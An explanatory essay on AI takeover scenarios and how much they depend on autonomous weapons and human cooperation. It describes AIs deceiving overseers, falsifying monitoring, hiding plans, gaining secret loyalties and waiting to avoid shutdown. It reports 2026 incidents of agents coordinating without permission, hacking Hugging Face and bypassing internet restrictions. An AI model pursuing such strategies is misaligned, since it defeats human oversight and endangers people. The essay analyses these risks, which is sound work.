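Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration, not a forecast. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who share their view typically think nobody can predict exactly what an escaped superintelligence would do, but expect that human life would not survive it. The usual comparison is with chess, where a beginner who can't guess a champion's next move can still guess who will win. But chess players start with equal forces, and a beginner might beat a champion who started with only a king. Humans would start with control of the electricity, the factories and the AI's own computers.

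### Many ordinary minds instead of one genius

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that the danger doesn't require superintelligence. In his scenario, AI systems are about as capable as a skilled remote worker, and are dangerous because there are so many of them.

His estimate compares the computing needed to train an AI with the computing needed to run it. He assumed that training would take 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and that one copy would need 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second to run. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the AI could instead run 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent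 of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more copies.

These numbers could be wrong by a large factor because they depend on uncertain assumptions about how much computing a human-level AI needs. A developer that spent its whole budget on training would also need the same amount of money again to run the copies. Karnofsky answered that a developer with such a valuable AI would soon find the money.

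Karnofsky asked whether AI systems could defeat humanity if they worked together, leaving aside whether they would want to. Their main weakness would be that people could shut down the data centres. They would therefore need what he called an AI headquarters, somewhere with computers that nobody would switch off. They could get people to rent or buy the property by paying, deceiving or threatening them, or by promising them good treatment later. Or the AIs might stay on a company's own machines while appearing to do their normal work. From there they could do research, make money, break into other systems and build up enough military strength to win.

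Karnofsky expected that widely used AIs might already operate drones, which would make a headquarters easier to defend. He also described a world in which humans run only a few AIs and keep them away from most computers. In that world, a single AI might break out, find a few allies and rent servers in their names, and the operation might look like an ordinary trading firm from outside. In both scenarios, the AIs can start without weapons but eventually need some to defeat humanity.

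The number of AIs might matter less if they didn't all have the same goals. Readers of the essay pointed out that even a small difference in goals might stop two powerful AIs from cooperating. Karnofsky thought that systems trained in similar ways had a reasonable chance of sharing goals, or of coordinating more easily with each other than with humans, but he was not certain.

### Getting rich instead of fighting

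An AI that wanted power might do better by obeying the law. Bales compares AI systems with countries. A country can get what another produces by invading or by trading, and even a completely selfish government may prefer to trade, because war harms the winner too. Trade also gives both sides more to lose if they fight later.

A more optimistic version of the argument holds that AIs much more capable than people could easily kill them but would have little reason to, since people would be no threat. The AIs could become far richer than humans by selling their work. AIs that owned property would want secure property rights, because a legal system that let them rob humans might later let newer AIs rob them. Societies don't seize the savings of everyone over 80, even though the young could easily overpower the old. Humans might likewise live on investments and pensions after their work lost its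 value.

Critics of this picture reply that an AI might not get rich so easily, because if anyone can train another AI to do the same job, competition would push down what each one earns. They add that an AI might obey the law only until it could break it without punishment. People whose work is worth nothing may still live on valuable land, and AIs might make more from mining a city for raw materials than from trading with its inhabitants. In human history, weaker groups with valuable resources have often lost them, even when the stronger group was divided.

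Humans could lose control even if the outcome is peaceful. Bales describes a future in which people have most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would be disenfranchised, though nobody would have been hurt. Some people would not call that a catastrophe, and Bales leaves the question partly open. Others think that most of humanity's potential lies beyond the Earth, so they would consider losing it peacefully about as bad as losing it in a war.

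Power that an AGI gained lawfully could also make a later takeover harder to stop. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the worry that governments might grant AI systems rights, including a right not to be deactivated. People would then have given up their simplest defence, shutting the system down, before they knew they needed it.

Humans might not give up power so easily. When members of the reading group discussed an AI that made trillions of dollars by trading shares, one predicted that the world would shut down electronic trading before it let a single trader become so dominant. Buyers would then have to turn up in person and sign on paper. While humans still write the laws, they can change them when somebody becomes too rich, although governments have often been slow to do this with rich humans.

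Humans could also lose control without any AI seeking power, if institutions simply stopped needing them.

### Why an AI would avoid a fight

These stories differ in how intelligent the AI is and whether anyone dies, but they give similar reasons for expecting it to avoid an open fight. Violence would reveal the AI's aims. Bales expects that people would retaliate with the help of other AI systems, perhaps by trying to shut the hostile one down. Karnofsky compares hostile AIs to rebels who avoid hopeless attacks on their government and wait until they can all rise together. Butterick expects a successful AGI to go unnoticed for a long time, because it would depend on people and would avoid provoking them. He suggests that it would hand out benefits, as dictators have often done to keep the public quiet.

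A war would also destroy things the AI needs. Data centres use huge amounts of electricity, and the factories that make advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. An AI that fought its way to power might end up with a ruined economy and no way to replace its own hardware.

This reasoning is sound if the AI has time. If it expects its developers to retrain it next month, or to replace it with a newer model with different goals, waiting could be riskier for it than fighting. A government that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack early for the same reason. Suspicious developers could put an AI in this position without meaning to. Butterick's AGI and Bostrom's can both be patient because nobody suspects them.

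### How long could hundreds of agents keep a secret?

An incident that became public in July 2026 gave evidence about how well current AI systems hide what they are doing. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are programs that can carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and about 700 joined the attack.

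The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hundreds of agents had cooperated in a way that OpenAI had tried to prevent. But they did not keep the attack itself secret, since Hugging Face noticed it within days.

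METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Its account contains no evidence that they were trying to gain lasting power. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can coordinate without permission, but much weaker evidence that they would plan a takeover. It might even be evidence against a long deception, because agents with a secret plan would probably have avoided an attack that was bound to be noticed.

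A plan is harder to keep secret when more agents know about it. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the plan, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 70 per cent. Karnofsky's estimate has 300 million agents. For that many to have even odds of keeping the secret, each would need a chance of less than one in 430 million of revealing it. The chances would not really be independent, because copies of the same AI would tend to make the same mistakes, and perhaps only a few copies would have to know the plan. Even so, secrecy is harder for an AI that relies on numbers for its strength than for a single superintelligence.

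Discovery might not be enough to stop an AGI from taking power. Karnofsky predicted that people would catch some AIs misbehaving and carry on using AI anyway. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), and it began releasing a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. But when an agent got around its internet restrictions later that month, OpenAI stopped the training run and said it would pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). These events partly support Karnofsky's prediction, but they also support the view that an AI that reveals itself too early risks being switched off.

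The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulations to measure how often an AI completes attacks on targets outside its assignment. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. The result doesn't measure how often the public version would do the same, but it does suggest that the more capable model was also more likely to exceed its instructions.

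None of this shows how well an AI could hide if it were really trying. People learn about deceptions only when they fail, so the absence of known long-term plots is only modest evidence that there are none.

### Would people help it?

Every route needs human help at first, so an AI's ability to persuade people matters a great deal. The strongest recent evidence of this ability comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. In the study, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

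The donations make this stronger evidence than an opinion survey, because people had to give something up. But giving to charity is legal, cheap and respectable. An AI planning a takeover would need some of its helpers to keep secrets for months, ignore growing suspicions and perhaps commit crimes. Professional canvassers are not trained to get people to do that, so outperforming them is weak evidence that an AI could.

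An AI could split its plan into harmless-looking jobs and pay different people to do them, none of whom would need to know the purpose. It would need money and good organisation more than exceptional charm. Researchers have demonstrated nothing close to the old claim, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that a superintelligence could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal.

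### Other AIs as defenders

Bostrom's scenario has a single superintelligence, whereas Bales considers a world in which several advanced systems compete. Humans might then ally with some of them against the others. Even AIs less capable than the attacker could narrow the gap between it and humanity, for example by checking its work or searching for intrusions.

This defence works only if the defending AIs don't join the attacker. About 500 of OpenAI's 1,200 agents stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face, but an agent that stays out does little to help defenders unless it also warns somebody. If most of the world's AIs were copies of a few models, a fault in one model could affect a large share of the defenders at once. Developers could reduce this danger by having AIs with different training watch each other.

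The defenders also have to act in time. Some readers of Karnofsky's essay thought that clear warnings of an AI takeover would unite people more easily than a civil war does, since almost nobody would benefit if the AI won. They conceded that humanity has a poor record of cooperating on global problems.

### Who would run the power stations?

An AI that killed everyone with a pathogen would soon need machines to repair power lines, mine metals and make chips. RAND's study of extinction listed the ability to keep going without humans as one of four things an AI would need. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, an imaginary AI researches robotics and nanomachines to solve this problem, and Bostrom's imagined superintelligence has microscopic factories. Nobody knows whether machines like that are possible.

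Ordinary robots could do the work if there were enough of them. Millions of robots would be hard to hide, but the AI might not need to hide them, because companies could build them to save labour, as the survivors do in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. The AI would then only have to wait, but probably for years, and developers could discover its plan or replace it in that time.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not limit repair robots, because they are not weapons. Even in a world without armed drones, an AI could still have everything it needed to survive without people. Those who fear a covert takeover therefore have more reason to watch how much of the economy can run without humans than to watch the number of autonomous weapons.

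An AI that took control without killing people could leave them in their jobs and so keep the workers it needs. Butterick expects this because humans are plentiful and, in his view, easy to manipulate. But those workers could stop working if they found out what was happening.

Bales sees a similar difficulty with an AI taking power by controlling people. A weak AI can't control humans, and a very strong one would gain little from their labour and have little to fear from them. Coercion therefore makes sense only for an AI between these extremes. Bales does not think this makes a stronger AI safe, since it might still take the resources that humans need.

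### How much would removing the weapons change?

An AGI could take power without autonomous weapons, but they might still add to the risk by making a takeover easier, especially for an AGI that isn't very good at other methods.

Suppose an AI tries to take over using covert methods that have a 90 per cent chance of working, and that if they fail, armed machines give it a 30 per cent chance of winning anyway. Its total chance of success is 93 per cent, so the weapons account for about 3 per cent of the risk. If the covert methods had only a 10 per cent chance of working, the total would be 37 per cent, and the weapons would account for 27 of those 37 points, or nearly three-quarters.

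These numbers are invented, but they show how the two sides can both reason correctly and still disagree. People who picture Bostrom's superintelligence will think autonomous weapons hardly matter, while those who picture an AI that hides its aims badly, faces capable defenders and needs human workers will think the weapons could matter a great deal. That weaker AI would also be less likely to win. The systems of 2026 are much closer to the weaker AI, since they cooperate without permission and persuade people well but get caught within days. Nobody knows how long AI will stay at that level, or whether an AI that had passed it would reveal it.

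## When would an AGI takeover depend on armed machines?

An AI only somewhat more capable than people might not be able to build secret factories or design a perfect disease. But if armies and companies had already put AI in charge of drones, robots and laboratories, it could use them to take power. Those who expect this think ordinary weapons would be enough for a takeover, though an AI might also win in other ways.

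### An adviser that nobody understands

One version of the argument is modeled on Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

In this story, an AI company relies on an AI system for advice about how to train its models and spend its money. The staff don't understand how the system works, but they keep it secret because its advice puts them ahead of their competitors. The system is hostile to humans. It quietly gains control of the company, breaks into rival laboratories in the United States and China, and installs copies of itself in their best models. The staff of each laboratory think they have their own AI. Any laboratory that becomes frightened and switches its AI off falls behind the others.

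Next, the AI persuades one of the laboratories to let it build robots and drones. These are so profitable that within a few years the economies and armies of Russia, China and the United States all depend on them. The AI might also start a war between these countries, because a country at war risks losing if it automates slowly.

By this point in the story, people can't follow events without the AI's help. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, by Paul Christiano, explains how this could happen. Christiano, who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), points out that AI systems may have seen far more data about their own field than any person has, and that they think quickly and are very numerous. Companies may also automate the work of understanding these systems. The AI in the story exploits this by falsifying what human experts see on their monitoring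 systems, as Stuxnet did.

In the story, the AGI attacks only after people have lost control, so its choice of weapon hardly matters. It could use the military drones, a virus from an automated laboratory, or both at once. Other possibilities are household robots with kitchen knives, and 3D printers in people's homes that all make attack drones on the same day.

According to the story, the AI has to automate the economy before it can manage without human workers, and that is harder than killing people. People would probably help with the automation, since it would make many of them rich.

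This plan doesn't require rapid progress in AI and could take 20 years, but the AI would have to avoid discovery throughout. The Stuxnet worm only had to deceive the staff of one plant about one kind of machine, and security researchers still found it in 2010. The AI would have to deceive several governments about almost everything, while those governments spied on one another. But it would also be a much better hacker than Stuxnet's makers and would control many of the tools that investigators use. Nobody knows whether these advantages would outweigh the greater difficulty of the task.

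### Christiano's "more boring ways"

Eliezer Yudkowsky often describes an AI that builds nanotechnology (machines the size of molecules) and overpowers humanity in one move. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano calls this very unlikely. He thinks that by the time an AI could do it, other AIs would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research. He argues that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hide their abilities. An AI able to develop nanotechnology would therefore follow others that had done something only slightly less impressive.

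Christiano gives drones a small role in an AI takeover. He thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like a sudden coup, and that people might speed it up by letting AI control killer robots. However, he estimates that the coup would come less than a year earlier in a world full of such robots than in one where AI did only research and development.

Christiano offers no calculation for this estimate. Even if it is right, the lost time might matter, because he also expects AI to make alignment research much faster before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. A few months of research at that point could achieve as much as years today.

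An earlier exchange shows why people disagree about how much attention robot armies deserve. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes AI systems that seek influence and spread through the economy and government. Eventually people could not recover if many of these systems failed at once, and the systems no longer have anything to gain by behaving well. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that the essay's wording misled readers into thinking that no robot army seizes control in this scenario. A journalist at Vox had apparently read it that way.

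Christiano agreed that this was a misreading, because control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. But he didn't want to emphasise the robots. He expected humanity to lose before any robot army could defeat all humans united, since there are easier ways to lose than a straightforward war. Readers who pictured such a war might think that unity would save them. Shulman replied that the AI would end up controlling the means of force whatever route it took, and that saying so helps people understand the outcome.

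Christiano looks for the last moment when people could have prevented the disaster, while Shulman describes the world after it. Armed machines could be everywhere in that world without having caused the takeover.

### The race ending of AI 2027

In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues present a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the "race" ending, one of two, an American company keeps using an AI that its safety researchers suspect of working against them. That AI designs a successor, Agent-5, which is secretly loyal to it instead of to the company.

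In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off. It therefore waits and makes itself indispensable to senior officials. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is using AI to design terrifying weapons, and it promises to deliver weapons that can resist them within a few months. The commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

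Both countries then set up special zones where AI directs factory construction. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. At that rate, three months' output would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves.

By 2029 the United States and China both have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers and bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, but they never fight a war with them. The American and Chinese AIs instead arrange a peace deal in which a single new AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs that designed it, though people think it will serve both countries.

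In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them silently infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

The disease therefore causes nearly all the deaths. The arms race matters more earlier, because it gives both governments a reason to build the factories and let AI run their armies. But most of the new factories' capacity goes into making more factories. An AI could also have recommended this on economic grounds, though governments might then have built them more slowly.

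The story's timeline also suggests that weapons did not decide the outcome. The story describes December 2027 as probably the last month when humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future, but the commanders don't take humans out of the loop until the following year.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that the attack would work. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he calls death by disease "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes. He also objects that the scenario gives AI superpowers to only one side, when the defenders would have AI too. Kokotajlo answered, in the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, that people in the race ending never learn how to make AIs loyal to them, so their own AI defenders would be no help.

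If Buterin is right about the disease, drones would matter much more to a takeover. Others have also argued that each increase in a virus's lethality is harder to achieve than the last, and that nobody can be sure how a new virus will behave until it spreads. A disease that killed 90 per cent of people would leave about 800 million alive. They would have every reason to attack the AI's data centres, and an AI with no armed machines might well lose to them.

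### Why an AI might want military power

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that any AI with worldwide or very long-term goals would try to gain military power. Its owners, governments, rival developers or other AIs might stop it, so it would need a way to defeat them. Even a benevolent AI might seek such power if it wanted to protect everyone on Earth.

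Turchin and Denkenberger define militarisation broadly, as creating instruments that can kill an opponent or change the opponent's will without negotiation. Hacking tools would count, so an AI could become a military power in this sense without owning any drones.

They also suggest that a young AI with little time would prefer crude plans that were easy to work out, such as provoking a nuclear war, making a simple biological weapon or infecting existing robots with a computer virus. An AI that could develop nanotechnology could probably win without killing anyone.

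The number of competitors matters too. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that if 1,000 teams were equally likely to succeed at any time during one year, the second would typically succeed about eight hours after the first. They admit most real teams were working on narrow AI, so the gap could be much longer. But they think slow progress would leave several AIs with similar abilities, and that each would then spend more on destructive hardware and less on subtle ways to influence people.

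Turchin and Denkenberger also expect an AI that works with its owners to do better than one that escapes. An escaped AI would struggle to hide from people while making major changes to itself. Owners who wanted to dominate the world would protect their AI and help it if its self-improvement went wrong. Turchin and Denkenberger think these owners would most likely be military. The AI could betray its owners after they had won together.

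This is the clearest case of people handing over weapons, because the owners want the AI to have them. But autonomous weapons are only the lowest layer of such a system, below layers that would plan strategy, command every military unit, warn of nuclear attacks, design new weapons and conduct cyberwarfare. Turchin and Denkenberger think autonomous weapons may be the safest part of military AI. A false nuclear warning, for example, could start a catastrophe without any drones.

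### What if the weapons weren't there?

The counterfactual test is to remove autonomous weapons from a takeover story and check whether the takeover still succeeds. In the altered story, a treaty has worked perfectly and no army owns a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, but everything else stays the same, including piloted drones, nuclear weapons, laboratories and factory robots. The AI can still make its own weapons, because a treaty between governments would not stop it.

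Autonomous weapons are necessary if the takeover would probably fail without them. They are helpful if it could succeed without them, but more slowly or with a greater risk of failure. They are dispensable if removing them would make little difference. The table uses these categories to classify six cases, none of which was written to address whether a takeover depends on autonomous weapons.

| Scenario | Role of autonomous weapons | Reason |
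|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's hidden superintelligence | Dispensable | It invents its own weapons and makes them in secret. |
| The adviser that nobody understands | Dispensable | It already controls the economy and what people see, and it could kill them with a virus. |
| The race ending of *AI 2027* | Helpful | Disease kills most people, but drones kill the survivors, and the arms race speeds up the building of robots. |
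| Christiano's influence-seeking systems | Helpful | Without robot armies, leaders would still have soldiers who obeyed them, though the economy would depend on AI. |
| Agent-5 attempts a coup in December 2027 | Necessary | It has no robot economy yet, and people could switch it off unless something stopped them by force. |
| Turchin and Denkenberger's military AI betrays its owners | Necessary | Human troops who had fought for it against an enemy might refuse to fight against their own government. |

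The military AI is the case where the need for armed machines is least clear. If it controlled nuclear weapons, it might threaten its owners into obedience without troops. The early coup might fail even with armed machines, which is one reason Agent-5 prefers to wait.

In this table, autonomous weapons matter most when an AI has to use force before people depend on it or while they can still resist, and least when it can wait until people can't resist.

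### What would change the answer

Faster AI progress makes autonomous weapons less important to a takeover. An AI that became vastly superhuman within weeks might have little time to use ordinary drones and soon not need them. With slower progress, an AI might spend years at a level where it could win a fight with good weapons but not without them. Armies would also have more time to buy autonomous weapons, although developers would have more time to discover what the AI was planning.

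Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear a more capable successor, much as humans have reason to fear AI. If so, self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, and AI progress may be slower. Salib concludes that regulators should pay more attention to other risks from AI. Human developers could still improve the AI themselves, but an AI that refused to build a successor might remain for longer at a level where ordinary weapons could decide whether a takeover succeeded.

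Weapons could matter more, for defence as well as attack, if there are rival AIs. Shulman imagines a world where AIs have taken over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI systems and robot army remain under human control. Japan might need its autonomous weapons to survive. Removing such weapons from every country would disarm the people resisting the AIs as well as the AIs themselves, so the test can show that autonomous weapons reduce the risk in some scenarios.

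If there were millions of general-purpose robots, an AI would hardly need purpose-built weapons, because a robot that can use a drill can probably use a rifle. If there were very few, the AI would still need human workers, and armed machines might help it force them to work. Today there are many drones and few general-purpose robots, but people still have to arm and launch most of the drones, so an AI could not keep them flying by itself for long.

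One successful attack on an army's computers might give an AI control of many weapons. In 2018, Eckersley warned armed forces in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* that opponents could fool or hack their AI systems. Swarms might make this problem worse. One specialist told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the dramatic change with swarms was in command and control, because they could coordinate faster and on a larger scale than humans can. An AI that captured the software coordinating a swarm could redirect the whole swarm.

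The Russian Molniya drones from the attacks on Zaporizhzhia would be much harder to steal, because they had no antenna through which someone could hijack them in flight. An attacker would have had to alter their software before launch, although a single change could affect thousands of drones if they all used the same software. Piloted drones need a radio link, and an AI that captured it could choose the targets itself. The drone would then function as an autonomous weapon, even though its owners had never bought one. How an army's weapons are connected may therefore matter more for a takeover than whether they are officially autonomous.

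An AI might also do without physical weapons. MINT's research survey *AI in War and by the Military* reports that Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that the most urgent threat from military AI comes from software agents that plan and carry out cyber operations on their own. These agents could copy themselves, run on many computers at once and store their data in several places, so destroying every armed drone would not affect them.

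Finally, the weapons that armies already own matter less if an AI can make its own. Turchin and Denkenberger mention the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's objection that building an army would make an AI too visible. He expects it to seize existing nuclear weapons instead, or to make something small, perhaps biological. If he is right, an AI that needed a large force of drones would have to take one from people who already had it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI avoids this problem because governments proudly build the army for it.

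### Would an AI that controlled every army already have won?

Some sceptics reply that arming an AI never decides whether humanity survives. They argue that if an AI misuses its weapons, its operators will try to stop it. If the operators succeed, humanity recovers, though possibly after a terrible disaster. If they can never stop it, the AI was capable enough to have obtained weapons without their help.

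This argument assumes that the weapons don't affect whether the operators can switch the AI off. Operators might be able to switch off an AI that has only computers, but find the same AI too dangerous to approach once thousands of drones guard its data centres. Similarly, a palace guard can overthrow a king who could easily have dismissed the same men if they had been unarmed servants.

The sceptics have a stronger case when the takeover is by hacking. To capture every army's weapons, an AI would have to defeat the security of rival countries. An AI that could do this could probably also break into power grids, banks and laboratories. It would have won, or nearly won, before using any weapons, so removing the drones would not stop it.

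But an AI may not have to capture weapons, because people may give them to it. A general might put an AI in command because an enemy has done the same, even if the AI could not have taken command by force. The AI might be persuasive and useful but unable to defeat an army's security. Its control of the weapons would then depend on the general's decision, and if the general decided otherwise, the AI could be too weak to take over.

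An AI might also control one powerful army while humans still controlled the others. It would then need that army's weapons to defeat the countries that could still fight back.

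## What happens when rulers no longer need human soldiers?

A general who puts an AI in command of an army may lose control of it, but machines that obeyed perfectly would create a different danger. Ruling a country by force has always required many people to carry the guns, make the arrests and guard the prisons, and those people can refuse. Replacing them with armed machines that follow every order would remove that check. A small group could then seize power suddenly, or existing governments could gradually stop needing their citizens and stop listening to them.

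### A coup that failed because soldiers refused

On 19 August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken over from President Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they had confined to his holiday home in Crimea. The group included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so it formally commanded almost all the armed force in the country. It sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, denounced the coup from the Russian parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered outside to protect him.

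The plotters planned to storm the building, but officers of Alpha, the KGB's elite assault unit, were unwilling to do it. Several army commanders stalled or contacted Yeltsin, and a few tank crews had already changed sides. On 21 August the defence minister withdrew the troops, and the coup collapsed.

Refusals like these encourage more refusals. An officer may go to prison for joining a coup that fails or resisting one that succeeds, so each officer tries to guess what the others will do. Every tank crew that visibly changes sides makes the coup look weaker to the rest. Because officers act on these guesses, plotters hurry to seize television stations and announce that they have already won.

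If the same plotters had commanded armed machines that accepted any order from the defence ministry, they would not have needed Alpha's officers to agree to an assault. The machines could have driven the crowd away and killed anyone who stayed, and no tank crew could have gone over to Yeltsin. The plotters would have needed perhaps a dozen people to cooperate instead of thousands.

A coup is safer for its leaders when fewer people can ruin it by refusing to help. If each person it needs has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, a coup that needs 100 people will succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, while one that needs five will succeed 77 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, and they assume that people decide independently, which real officers don't.

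The coup of 1991 might have failed even with machines in place of soldiers, because the plotters themselves were hesitant and one of them withdrew the troops.

Even human soldiers are an unreliable check on a ruler, because a refusal stops him only if he can't quickly find somebody else. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, a court later sent him to prison, and in June the army killed at least several hundred people.

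### Loyal machines, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought wrote the main study of this danger, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that once AI is more broadly capable than humans, a very small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy. They describe three ways it could happen.

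A head of state or a general could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to him personally rather than to the law or his office. In the altered version of the Moscow coup, for example, the leader already has legal authority over the forces, and the machines only remove his need to persuade anyone.

The head of an AI company could instead build systems with a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass an army's security tests, then carry out a coup once deployed. If the company uses its current AI to help train the next one, the loyalty might also pass to later systems.

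In the third case, a few senior people in a company or government have AI that nobody else can use. They use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and hack into computers, building up power until they can stage a coup.

Autonomous weapons are central to a coup carried out by loyal machines, since they replace the people who might refuse to take part. A secret loyalty would be much more dangerous in an AI that guarded the parliament than in one that could act only through a computer. Exclusive access to advanced AI might bring power without any weapons, if hacking and persuasion worked well enough. A leader who used AI in any of these ways would also have few humans left to keep watch over it. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that the AI might then be able to take power for itself very easily.

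All of this requires much better machines than armies now have. The drones in Ukraine can't arrest anyone or hold a street overnight, so a president who tried to stage a coup with them would still need thousands of soldiers.

### Amodei's "fingers on the button"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026. He described a "swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). A powerful AI would control each drone locally, and an even more powerful one would coordinate the swarm across the world.

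In March he said that soldiers follow orders but can still question or refuse an unlawful command, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). He warned that if drones replaced them, a very small group, or a single leader, could in theory control an army of ten million.

Ten million drones at $500 each would cost $5 billion, about 0.5 per cent of what the United States spent on its armed forces in 2025. Ukraine could build that many in about five years at its 2024 rate of production. But ten million piloted drones would need ten million pilots, more people than any army in the world has. For now, the shortage of software that can replace pilots protects people more than the price of drones does.

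For this risk, the number of people a weapon needs matters more than whether it meets the legal definition of an autonomous weapon. If one loyal operator could choose targets for 10,000 drones, those drones would not be autonomous weapons in the strict sense. But a ruler would need only 1,000 such operators for Amodei's army of 10 million drones, and he could probably find them.

Amodei does not want to prohibit autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he sees legitimate uses for them in defending democracies. He mainly worries that there could be too few "fingers on the button", letting a handful of people operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests new laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to protect civil liberties in an age of powerful AI. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word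 essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) considered Amodei's remedies more worth reading than his warnings.

A drone built to stop an invasion can also clear a public square, so a government can't buy only the defensive kind. It can require several independent people to approve any use at home, in the way that nuclear launch crews work in pairs so that no single officer can fire. But this rule only helps if the leader can't change the software that enforces it.

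### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A month after Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons. The two sides were still in court in late 2026.

RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic permitted the use of Claude for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. However, Anthropic's contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

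In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Around the same time, Anthropic raised concerns about how the armed forces had used Claude in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Officials began to doubt that they could rely on Claude during operations. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

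On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. But the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

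According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Anthropic argued that the best current AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon replied that commanders could not be sure Claude would perform a lawful task when needed. The Pentagon had some grounds for this concern, since Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic later resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

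Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, put the department's case more bluntly on CNBC on 20 November. He called Anthropic a supply chain risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do", and complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His claim about weapons development is hard to reconcile with RedState's account, in which Anthropic permitted it.

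The courts have disagreed, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one of the designations unlawful. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no basis to believe the company would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her ruling.

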